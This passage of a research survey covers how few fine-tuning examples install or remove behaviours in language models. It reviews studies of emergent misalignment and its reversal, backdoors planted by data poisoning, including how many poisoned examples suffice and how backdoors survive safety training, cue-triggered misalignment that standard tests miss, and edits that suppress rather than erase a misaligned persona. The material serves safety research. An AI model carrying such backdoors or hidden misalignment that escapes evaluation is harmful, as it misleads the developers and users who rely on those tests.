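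Wang and colleagues put the number of examples at 120, but 35 batches of four make 140, and elsewhere they mention 200 examples and "a few hundred". All of these figures are small next to the 6,000 insecure examples, but the gap in training updates was smaller. One pass through the insecure examples takes about 94 updates at the team's usual batch size, so re-alignment would have used about 2% as many examples but more than a third as many updates.

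The 44 questions also made the recovery look more complete than it was. On a broader set of 179 prompts, every kind of misaligned behaviour became less common as training on secure code continued, but some kinds were still above their baseline after 180 updates, or 720 examples. The researchers used a model trained only on secure code as the baseline, because any fine-tuning makes GPT-4o state more falsehoods.

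The subject of the good examples mattered too. After re-alignment, the copy trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on health advice. In the health-advice copy, the toxic persona feature became less active but did not return to its original level. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the original subject reverse more of the earlier fine-tuning, while good examples from another subject mainly suppress its spread to other topics. They started from a single misaligned model, and they caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

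### Whether re-alignment lasts

In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues tested what happens when a re-aligned model is trained on bad data again. They used a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and 6,000 questions about money. Each question had a risky answer from an existing dataset and a safe answer written by GPT-4o. They trained the model with LoRA on the risky answers, then on the safe ones, then on the risky ones again. In other runs they began and ended with the safe answers. During training they regularly asked the model eight standard questions, 50 times each.

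The risky answers quickly made the model misaligned, and the safe ones reversed this within five updates, or 40 examples. When the researchers resumed training on the risky answers, the model stayed aligned, so a small amount of safe data seemed to have made it resistant to them.

Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so they shortened them to about the same number of tokens and repeated the experiment. The model still re-aligned soon after it began training on safe answers, but it was no longer immune, and further risky advice could misalign it again. In their summary, they also say that rapid re-alignment itself largely disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with the results they describe.

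Rao and colleagues don't explain how longer answers could protect a model. One possibility is that each long answer gave the model more tokens to learn from, so equal numbers of safe and risky examples were not equal amounts of training. The size of the effect is also unclear, since they show the misalignment rates only in charts and don't mention repeating the runs. They report similar trends with medical advice and conclude that emergent misalignment and re-alignment are both brittle effects that depend on superficial features of the data.

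Nadaf (2026) replied the same month in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The difference in length was in the safe answers that Rao and colleagues had produced for their experiment, not in the datasets that earlier researchers had used to show emergent misalignment. Correcting the difference removed the apparent immunity but not the misalignment.

One of Nadaf's own experiments supports this. A copy of the same Qwen model trained on bad data from four subjects gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time. A copy trained on harmless data with the same number of tokens and spread of subjects did so 1.0% of the time, so the amount of text can't explain the misalignment. However, Nadaf accepts that a superficial feature of the data had reversed one of the other study's conclusions.

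The reply seems right about where the problem lay, but it doesn't support the idea that re-alignment lasts. Wang and colleagues did not report trying to misalign their model again. If the corrected result holds, a developer who re-aligns a model and later fine-tunes it on more bad data should expect the misalignment to return.

Repeated rounds of harmful and corrective training may make a model somewhat resistant to both. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, put an 8-billion-weight Llama model through five rounds of harmful training, each followed by corrective training, and tested it on 1,900 unsafe questions. With each round, the harmful training tended to produce fewer unsafe answers, and the corrective training tended to leave more of them. The model's general abilities also declined modestly.

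This experiment concerned models' willingness to answer unsafe questions, which is a different problem from emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues gave their misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong effect. Small datasets can also weaken desirable behaviours, such as refusing unsafe requests.

Corrective training can also make a model worse when there is little to correct. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, most attempts to make a Gemma model unsafe had failed, but several kinds of corrective training then made it give more unsafe answers than before.

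### Misalignment that returns with a cue

A model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then fine-tuned separate copies on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chat prompts with helpful answers. The copy trained on 10,000 prompts almost never gave a misaligned answer to the eight standard questions.

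They then asked the same questions with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python text. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the coding tasks the model had learned to misbehave on. About ten of the 2,400 answers they collected (0.41%) were misaligned, and most of those came from two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

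Although that rate is very low, a trace of the misalignment remained after the model had trained on about 70 times as many good examples as Wang and colleagues had used. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, and when they took the good examples from Alpaca. The 44 questions in the OpenAI experiment had no coding cue, so that model could have kept a similar trace despite the 0.1% figure.

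Mixing in good examples from the start mostly hid the problem. When insecure code made up 20% of the data and ordinary chat the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under normal conditions and 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. The number-list experiments of Clarke and colleagues suggest this happens because a model trained on both kinds of example together can learn to tell them apart, and so learn when to misbehave.

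Good examples seem to have more effect when they come afterwards, although the two experiments were not designed to be compared. This fits OpenAI's advice to developers to take the most care over the data used near the end of training.

### Removing a backdoor

Only the attacker knows a backdoor's trigger, so a developer has to remove the behaviour without being able to test for it directly. Souly and colleagues tried this on two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that answered in German when the trigger appeared. One had learned the backdoor from 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000, and the other from 180 out of 10,000.

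The corrective examples were German questions with English answers, and none contained the trigger. The researchers meant them as a stand-in for safety training, in which a model learns to give harmless answers to harmful requests. Between 50 and 100 of these examples sharply weakened the backdoor but did not eliminate it. With at least 100, the attack success rate was below 30%. Removing most of the backdoor therefore took about as many examples as installing it, since 50 to 90 poisoned examples had been enough for an 80% success rate.

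Training on 2,000 corrective examples, in 250 updates, nearly eliminated the backdoor in the Pythia model that switched from English to German. Teaching the model to follow instructions first, with 52,000 examples from Alpaca, made no difference.

Training on ordinary data, which doesn't involve the unwanted behaviour, was much less efficient.

| Model | Backdoor | Later training | Attack success rate afterwards |
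|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers in German | 100 corrective examples | Below 30% |
| Pythia | Switches to German | 2,000 corrective examples | Close to zero |
| Pythia | Switches to German | At least 1.7 million sequences of ordinary text | Falling slowly |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | Complies with harmful requests | 100,000 ordinary examples | Close to zero |

In one Pythia run, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean text. Going from 100 to 200 clean batches would then weaken the backdoor about as much as going from 500 to 1,000, so each further reduction of the same size takes more clean text than the one before.

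The arrangement of the poisoned text also affected how long the backdoor lasted, even among models in which it had initially worked almost every time. In one model the backdoor faded faster at first than in another, but after 3,000 clean batches it was stronger in that model. Souly and colleagues had only three such cases and did not try to explain the difference.

Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes also made Pythia switch to German. Further training on clean text quickly stopped this, but the response to the real trigger faded only slowly. This would help an attacker, because a developer who tested a similar phrase would be less likely to notice anything wrong.

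Corrective examples probably worked faster because they train the choice between German and English directly, which ordinary English text hardly ever does. But a developer would not write 2,000 of them without some reason to suspect a switch to German. Ordinary safety training should therefore work best against backdoors that produce the kind of behaviour it already covers. The 2024 pretraining study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues fits this. Later training mostly removed the backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, while the one that produced gibberish survived.

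### Backdoors that outlast safety training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive further training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned an Anthropic Claude model to have backdoors, including one that made it write code with security flaws. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the code backdoor remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Souly and colleagues write that the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

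The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Souly and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which was the most effective kind of safety training in *Sleeper Agents*, especially for smaller models. Their Pythia model was fairly small. GPT-3.5 Turbo was large, but they suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a method like LoRA, which may have made the backdoor easier to remove.

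Newer studies show that factors other than size and hidden reasoning also affect whether a backdoor survives later training. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent kept its backdoor almost intact through all of its later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that backdoors designed to last could survive later fine-tuning almost completely.

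In one case, a hundred examples were enough to largely remove a backdoor, but they corrected exactly the right behaviour and nobody had designed the backdoor to resist correction. These results therefore don't establish how many examples are needed in general.

### Erasing a behaviour or suppressing it

When a behaviour disappears from tests, the model may have lost it or may only have stopped showing it under the conditions tested. The corrective examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, taught it to answer in English, but they never included the trigger, so they did not teach the model to ignore it. Some of the link between the trigger and German may well have remained, outweighed by a stronger tendency to write English.

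Erasing a behaviour can't mean removing every trace of it, because an ordinary model already contains much of what misbehaviour requires. Nadaf showed this by giving a Qwen model the same text twice, with an introduction that described the speaker as reckless in one version and careful in the other. The difference in the model's activations gave a small set of directions, called a subspace, that represents the type of speaker.

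Adding the subspace to the original model's activations caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned, even though that model had never trained on bad advice. Adding a random direction of the same strength had no such effect. A sensible standard is therefore to count a behaviour as erased if the model is no easier to push into it than a model that never learned it.

Nadaf used the same kind of push to test a repair, an edit to the model's weights meant to stop them from writing to the subspace. Nadaf then added the subspace back in increasing doses. If the edit had removed the tendency, restoring it should have taken a larger dose, and each further increase should have had less effect.

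The misaligned tendency reappeared in the edited model at the same dose as in the unedited one, and then grew about 1.2 times as steeply. When Nadaf located the subspace again in the edited model, about 97% of it lay within the space that the edit was meant to clear.

This is good but limited evidence that the edit only suppressed the tendency. Nadaf tested a single model, and measured the tendency by the probability the model assigned to prewritten misaligned answers rather than by the answers it gave. Two other edits also failed, but all three located the subspace in the weights in the same way, so an edit that located it differently might succeed.

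Preventing the behaviour worked better than removing it. When Nadaf blocked the subspace in the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking it only after fine-tuning, while the model wrote its answers, removed about 36% of the misalignment. However, blocking it during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training data. That is desirable when the advice is dangerous, but it would be a problem if the developer wanted the narrow behaviour without its side effects.

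Nadaf did not apply the dose test to models re-aligned with good examples, and wrote in July 2026 that nobody had yet certified whether any such repair removes a behaviour or only suppresses it. The GPT-4o results suggest at least some suppression, because the persona feature stayed above its original level after training on health advice, and a coding cue could still bring out a few misaligned answers after 10,000 good examples.

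A developer without access to a model's activations could test how quickly the behaviour comes back. Suppose the library wants its chatbot to stop recommending books, and 20 corrective examples are enough to stop it. The staff then train the chatbot to recommend books again and count how many examples it needs. If the behaviour took 200 examples to install the first time and returns after 30, the corrections had mostly suppressed it.

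The comparison needs one more chatbot, which trains on the 20 corrective examples but never had the habit. Further training can itself change how easily a model learns something. Souly and colleagues, for example, found that ordinary fine-tuning made their Llama model harder to poison with a few examples. If the chatbot that once had the habit relearns it no faster than the other chatbot learns it, that would be good evidence that the corrective examples erased the habit. Rao and colleagues trained models in both orders, so some were trained on the safe answers before the risky ones, but they did not report how many risky examples it took to misalign each kind of model.

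## Why so few examples suffice and what sets the number

Researchers have installed or reversed behaviours with training sets ranging from a single problem to several thousand examples. The table lists the main cases, ordered by number of examples. A blank cell means the figure is unknown.

| Behaviour | Examples | Tokens in them | Exposures | Updates that use them | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
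| Solving mathematics, by reinforcement learning on one problem | 1 | | about 2 million attempts | 16,000 | 100% |
| Computing an invented function from its code | 1 | | 5 | | |
| Answering in German after a trigger, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 | | 50 to 90 | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest dataset |
| Re-alignment of GPT-4o | at most 140 | | at most 140 | 35 | 100% |
| Gibberish after a trigger, 13 billion weights | 250 | 420,000 | 250 | up to 250 | 0.00016% of tokens |
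| Broad misalignment from career advice, OLMo | about 295 | | about 295 | about 18 | 100% |
| Solving mathematics, LIMO | 817 | | | | 100% |
| Answering as an assistant, LIMA | 1,000 | 750,000 | 5,000 to 10,000 | 156 to 313 | 100% |
| Solving mathematics, s1 | 1,000 | 4.7 million | 5,000 | 315 | 100% |
| Answering in German after a name, number lists | 5,000 | | 50,000 | about 8,200 | 4.8% |
| Broad misalignment from wrong advice, GPT-4o | 6,000 | | 6,000 | about 94 | 100% |

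The row for the invented function leaves out the 3,100 practice items that first taught the model how code relates to results. The last row assumes one pass through the data.

The ranking depends on whether we count examples, updates, tokens or share of the training data. Reinforcement learning on one problem used the fewest examples but the most updates. Training on wrong advice used the most examples but took only about 94 updates, fewer than LIMA or s1. LIMA and s1 used the same number of examples but different numbers of tokens. The gibberish backdoor and s1 took a similar number of updates, but their examples' shares of the training data differ by a factor of 625,000.

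The standard of success also varies between rows, so no column in the table ranks the behaviours by difficulty. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo had to work on 80% of triggered questions, whereas the model that learned functions from their code was right only 37% of the time.

### Task complexity

A thousand examples may contain very little that is new to a model, and training on text it already predicts well hardly changes its weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, therefore measures what a model lacks by the length, in bits, of the computer program needed to supply it.

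A task, in their definition, has a set of possible inputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring answers. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

C(T_δ) = min {length of P : score of P ≥ δ}.

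A self-contained program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would have to read English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long.

Now suppose the program can also use the weights θ of a language model, which do not count towards its length. The shortest program that reaches the target then has length C(T_δ | θ). This is no longer than before, because a program can simply ignore the weights. The difference,

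I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

is the information the model holds about the task at that score. If the shortest program took a billion bits without the model and 5,000 bits with it, the model would supply all but 5,000 of the billion.

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Any cutoff for "short" would be arbitrary, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

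No general procedure can find the shortest program, so they searched for short ones of three kinds:

- **A small dataset.** The program stores training examples in compressed form, unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The model itself does the compressing, so each example takes up as many bits as its loss. Predictable text takes up almost no room.
- **A small change to the weights.** The program stores a LoRA correction, usually at 16 bits per added weight. Even the thinnest correction to a table of 4,000 by 4,000 takes 128,000 bits, and a model contains many such tables. A variant of LoRA saves space by storing some weights less precisely.
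- **A prompt.** The program stores a few compressed examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and places them before every question.

A program's length also includes its Python script, but not the standard software libraries the script uses. Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, small datasets scored best at middle lengths, and the longest programs on the curve were changes to the weights.

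### What a few kilobytes can do

A 4,358-bit program raised OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2% on school mathematics. Most of the program was script, which alone takes 3,704 bits in a program that adds a prompt and 2,832 bits in one that trains on a small dataset. That leaves at most about 1,500 bits, or less than 200 bytes, for information about school mathematics.

With a program of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, the same model reached 78.4%. A single image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, is the same size. This program is about 275 times as long as the smaller one and scores six points higher, and even the longest programs did not do much better. This helps reconcile the hypothesis with the finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that accuracy keeps rising with more examples, because a little information can produce most of the improvement while the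 last few points may take far more.

Small programs also improved models on tasks other than mathematics. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. On a test of following simple rules, such as writing only in lower case, every model reached its best score with a little over ten million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

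Chen and colleagues separated superficial knowledge from deeper knowledge by retraining only the final table of weights. Their method did badly by this measure, giving programs that were neither short nor accurate. A skill may still need very little added information even if retraining that table can't bring it out.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, the best program they found for the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 solved 1.1% of the school mathematics problems. With pretrained weights, the best one solved 67.6%, but it was about five million bits long. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved on shorter ones. So pretraining made a high score possible, and a much shorter program could reach it after post-training. Part of this reduction in length may be specific to these tests, because the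 developers had included training data for both the mathematics and the rule-following test in post-training.

The numbers in the table may be so small partly because several of the experiments started from finished assistants such as GPT-4o, whose earlier training had already taught them much of what the new behaviour required.

### What an upper bound can show

All of these lengths are upper bounds. A working program of 4,358 bits proves that the task's complexity is at most 4,358 bits, but a shorter program may exist.

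Some of the bounds are probably very loose. Before post-training, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 50 billion bits. That is roughly 16 bits per weight, so the program presumably contained a complete retrained copy of the model. The training data came to only about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should produce the same weights and be less than a hundredth as long. The measured gap between pretrained and post-trained models therefore depends on the best programs found so far, and the true gap could be smaller.

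The information a model holds about a task is even harder to measure, because it depends on the shortest program that can do the task without any model. Nobody has a good way to search for that program, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not estimate how much information the model holds.

A short program also doesn't imply that few examples were needed to find it. Its length doesn't include the search that produced it, which for the changes to the weights involved training on up to 395,000 mathematics problems. Task complexity helps explain why few examples can be enough, but it can't be used to predict how many a particular training run will need.

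### A toy calculation

A simple model of learning shows how the number can be so small. Suppose a model has two ways of responding, its ordinary one and a new one, and the odds of the new one are one in a million. Suppose also that each training example is ten times as likely under the new behaviour as under the ordinary one. By Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a belief, every example multiplies the odds by ten:

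odds after n examples = 10⁻⁶ × 10ⁿ.

After three examples the odds are one to a thousand, so a developer would probably notice nothing. After six the odds are even, and after eight they are a hundred to one. The rise seems sudden, although each example multiplies the odds by the same factor of ten.

In general, if each example favours the new behaviour by a factor K, the number needed is

n = log(target odds / starting odds) / log K.

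The number of examples needed depends much more on the strength of each example than on the starting odds. If the starting odds were one in a billion rather than one in a million, reaching even odds would take nine examples instead of six. But if each example only doubled the odds, starting from one in a million would take 20 examples, and if each multiplied them by 1.1, it would take 145. Starting odds of zero stay at zero, as they do in reinforcement learning.

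This is an idealisation that assumes the model already contains the complete new behaviour, each example is separate evidence, and training follows Bayes' rule. All these experiments used gradient training, which changes the model in small updates and departs from the idealisation in several ways.

Training differed from Bayesian updating in four ways. The learning rate, which has no counterpart in Bayes' rule, strongly affected how many poisoned examples GPT-3.5 Turbo needed. The order of the examples mattered in the Llama experiments by Souly and colleagues, although it makes no difference under Bayes' rule. Repeating the number lists worked nearly as well as adding new ones, although seeing an identical example again should add no evidence. Enough ordinary examples nearly eliminated Llama's backdoor, although they fit both behaviours equally well and so should not have changed the odds.

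The training algorithm can even change what the model learns. In the experiment with obsolete bird names, Clarke and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with the simpler algorithm, under which Gemma had never learned to answer in German. Qwen3-8B still took on the manner of a 19th-century person, but the behaviour no longer depended on the name Michael. The examples were the same, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the examples alone.

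As in the toy calculation, when the attack success rate nears its ceiling, each additional poisoned example closes a roughly constant fraction of the remaining gap, according to the formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results. That fraction is around a tenth, compared with nine tenths in the toy calculation, so a real example seems to be much weaker evidence.

The number of examples needed also depends on the rule behind the behaviour. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of one to ten phrases, all of which had to appear in the input. Triggers with more phrases took more examples, and with ten phrases most runs failed even at 10,000 examples. An example that contains all ten phrases also fits simpler rules, such as one that requires only the first phrase. To rule those out, a model needs examples with only some of the phrases.

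### When the share of the data matters

Clean data barely raised the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor, but good advice suppressed emergent misalignment. The toy calculation suggests a reason. When an English question lacks the trigger, a model that always answers in English and one that switches to German only after the trigger give the English answer the same probability. Clean examples of this kind therefore don't change the odds between the two models, however many the dataset contains.

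Sound health advice in the training data lowers the odds that the model is one that gives bad health advice, because such a model is less likely to give sound answers. Suppose each bad answer multiplies the odds by ten and each good one divides them by ten. If the odds start at one in a million, reaching even odds takes six more bad answers than good ones. A dataset with 300 bad answers and 5,700 good ones would never come close, while the 300 bad answers alone would be far more than enough.

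Conflicting answers in the training data do not by themselves explain the difference. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. The data therefore contained equal numbers of compliant answers and refusals to the same kind of request, and the model could fit both because the trigger separated them. In the health mixtures that Wang and colleagues made at OpenAI, nothing in the question indicated whether the answer would be right or wrong.

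If this explanation is correct, bad examples that share some recognisable feature should behave like a backdoor even when nobody planned a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipe datasets in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

Neither model gave any misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. The researchers then rewrote the questions to mention the sea. After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. The safe recipes had confined the misalignment to one subject rather than removing it. The rates rose as the fraction of poisonous recipes grew.

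Their mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat show the same contrast more clearly. The cue was again the Python instruction.

| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned answers with the cue | Misaligned answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 22.3% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 25.0% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 31.2% | below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 43.3% | below 2.1% |

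For GPT-4o, raising the share of insecure code in the training data from 20% to 90% had little effect on misalignment when the cue was present. Without the cue, ordinary chat suppressed the misalignment even when chat made up only 10% of the data.

The kind of clean data also seems to matter. In the OpenAI mixtures, a dataset with 25% secure code and 75% insecure code still produced some misalignment on ordinary questions. Ordinary chat may have done better with a smaller share because it resembles the test questions, so it trains the model directly on how to answer them, and because it is easy to tell apart from insecure code. The two groups used different test questions and grading rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

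Earlier work on personas fits this account. Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, each following an unusual formatting instruction, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. According to Clarke and colleagues, the persona appeared only when the formatting instruction was present. After training on the 90 answers alone, it also appeared without the instruction. The ordinary examples, which outnumbered the bad ones 33 to one, limited where the persona appeared but did not prevent it.

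When no trigger separates the examples that carry a trait from the clean ones, a modest amount of clean data can block the trait. Clarke and colleagues cite a subliminal learning experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which replacing a quarter of the data with output from an unbiased teacher almost stopped the student from acquiring the trait.

Competition between good and bad examples can't by itself explain every result. On one of the standard questions, which offers the model a single wish, GPT-4o's misalignment under the Python cue fell at some points as the share of insecure code rose. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the difference was larger than chance would explain.

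Clarke and colleagues also removed the names from their number lists, which left no trigger, and the student never answered in German. The explanation predicts this for mixtures of poisoned and clean lists, but it also happened when every list was poisoned. In that experiment, the name must do more than separate poisoned data from clean data.

Another apparent exception comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr could not plant a general backdoor when they poisoned less than about 5% of the preference data, even though their attack used a trigger. But Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind did not test how the mix of clean and poisoned data affected success. Attacks that poisoned a low share of the data may have failed only because they used too few poisoned examples.

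The explanation is therefore well supported, but researchers could test it more directly. They could make two copies of a fixed set of wrong health answers, add a marker to the questions in one, and mix each copy with increasing amounts of sound health advice. If the explanation is right, the marked copy should keep its effect when the marker is present, while the unmarked copy should lose its effect.

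### Predicting how many examples a task needs

A developer would like to know how many examples are needed before paying people to write them. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried to predict this number from how much different examples agree in the changes they would make to a model.

For each example, training calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When the examples' gradients point in similar directions, a small weight update from one example also lowers the loss on the others.

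A short calculation shows the effect. If n gradients each have length 1 and every pair has cosine similarity c, their average has length

√(c + (1 − c)/n).

For 32 examples, this is about 0.47 when c is 0.2 and about 0.22 when c is 0.02. The update is less than half as large in the second case because more of the individual changes cancel out. Good and bad answers to the same question would also tend to cancel, though Je and Raffel did not study such mixtures.

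Researchers first measured how much data each of 30 tasks needed by fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 50 to 5,000 examples of each, changing all its weights. The tasks were mostly classification and question answering, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Accuracy jumped after only 50 examples on some tasks, while on others it barely moved at first and then rose sharply. The model's accuracy before training poorly predicted which pattern a task would follow.

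To summarise each task in one number, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 was the score before training and 1 was the higher of human performance and the model's own best result, which they treated as the highest attainable score. They then plotted rescaled accuracy against the logarithm of the number of examples and calculated the area under the curve, A. An area close to 1 means that a few examples are enough.

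The prediction works as follows:

1. Run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and pick out the 10% on which it is least confident.
2. Label 32 of these and calculate a gradient for each.
3. Take the median cosine similarity over all pairs of gradients.
4. Convert this to a predicted area A with a straight-line formula fitted to other tasks.
5. Draw the curve xᵖ, where p = (1 − A)/A and x is the position on the logarithmic scale, from 0 to 1. The area under this curve is exactly A.

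If the predicted area is 0.5, p is 1 and accuracy rises in a straight line on the logarithmic scale. On a scale from one example to 5,000, half of the possible improvement then takes about 71 examples and 80% takes about 910.

For each task, Je and Raffel fitted the formula to the other 29 and compared the predicted area with the measured one. The average error was 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using randomly chosen examples instead of low-confidence ones raised the error to 0.124. Predictions based on the size of the gradients or the model's average confidence had errors of 0.130 and 0.133. The rank correlation between gradient agreement and the measured area was 0.675, so the method separates tasks that need many examples from those that need few reasonably well, but often gets the order of similar tasks wrong.

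The error in the number of examples can differ from the 8.6% error in the area, so the practical results give a better idea of the accuracy. Je and Raffel compared their method with labelling all 5,000 examples at once, and with adding examples gradually, retraining each time.

| Target, as a share of the highest attainable score | Unneeded labels, using the prediction | Unneeded labels, using all 5,000 | Extra training runs, adding gradually |
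|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 219 | 3,860 | 3 |
| 80% | 748 | 3,209 | 4 |
| 90% | 701 | 2,602 | 5 |
| 95% | 1,115 | 1,699 | 5 |

The prediction sometimes underestimated the number of examples needed, so it required one extra training run on average. It saved a lot of labelling for a moderate target, but much less for a target near the top of the curve, where each small improvement takes many more examples.

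The method also worked with a Mistral and a Qwen model, but each needed its own straight-line formula. So anyone using a new model would have to measure the full curves for a range of tasks before predicting any others. With the Llama formula, the average error rose only slightly, to 0.109, on ten further tasks, including four that involved writing text.

Averaged over the 30 tasks, gradient agreement fell from 0.210 before training to 0.108 after 50 examples and 0.095 after 500. This fits most of the measured curves, in which later examples add less than earlier ones. It also means a prediction made for a base model may be wrong for the same model after further training.

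The predictions were less accurate for two broad collections of questions, one covering 57 subjects and the other medical entrance exams. After 10,000 examples, the model was still below about 75% of human performance on both, so the assumption that it would get near the top within 5,000 examples was wrong. Human performance was a poor estimate of what the model could reach.

That problem would be worse for most of the behaviours in the opening table. An assistant's manner has no natural highest score. Je and Raffel did not test backdoors or emergent misalignment, and their method measures agreement among examples of the task being taught. When a model is trained on wrong advice about cars, the training data contains no examples of the broad misalignment that follows.
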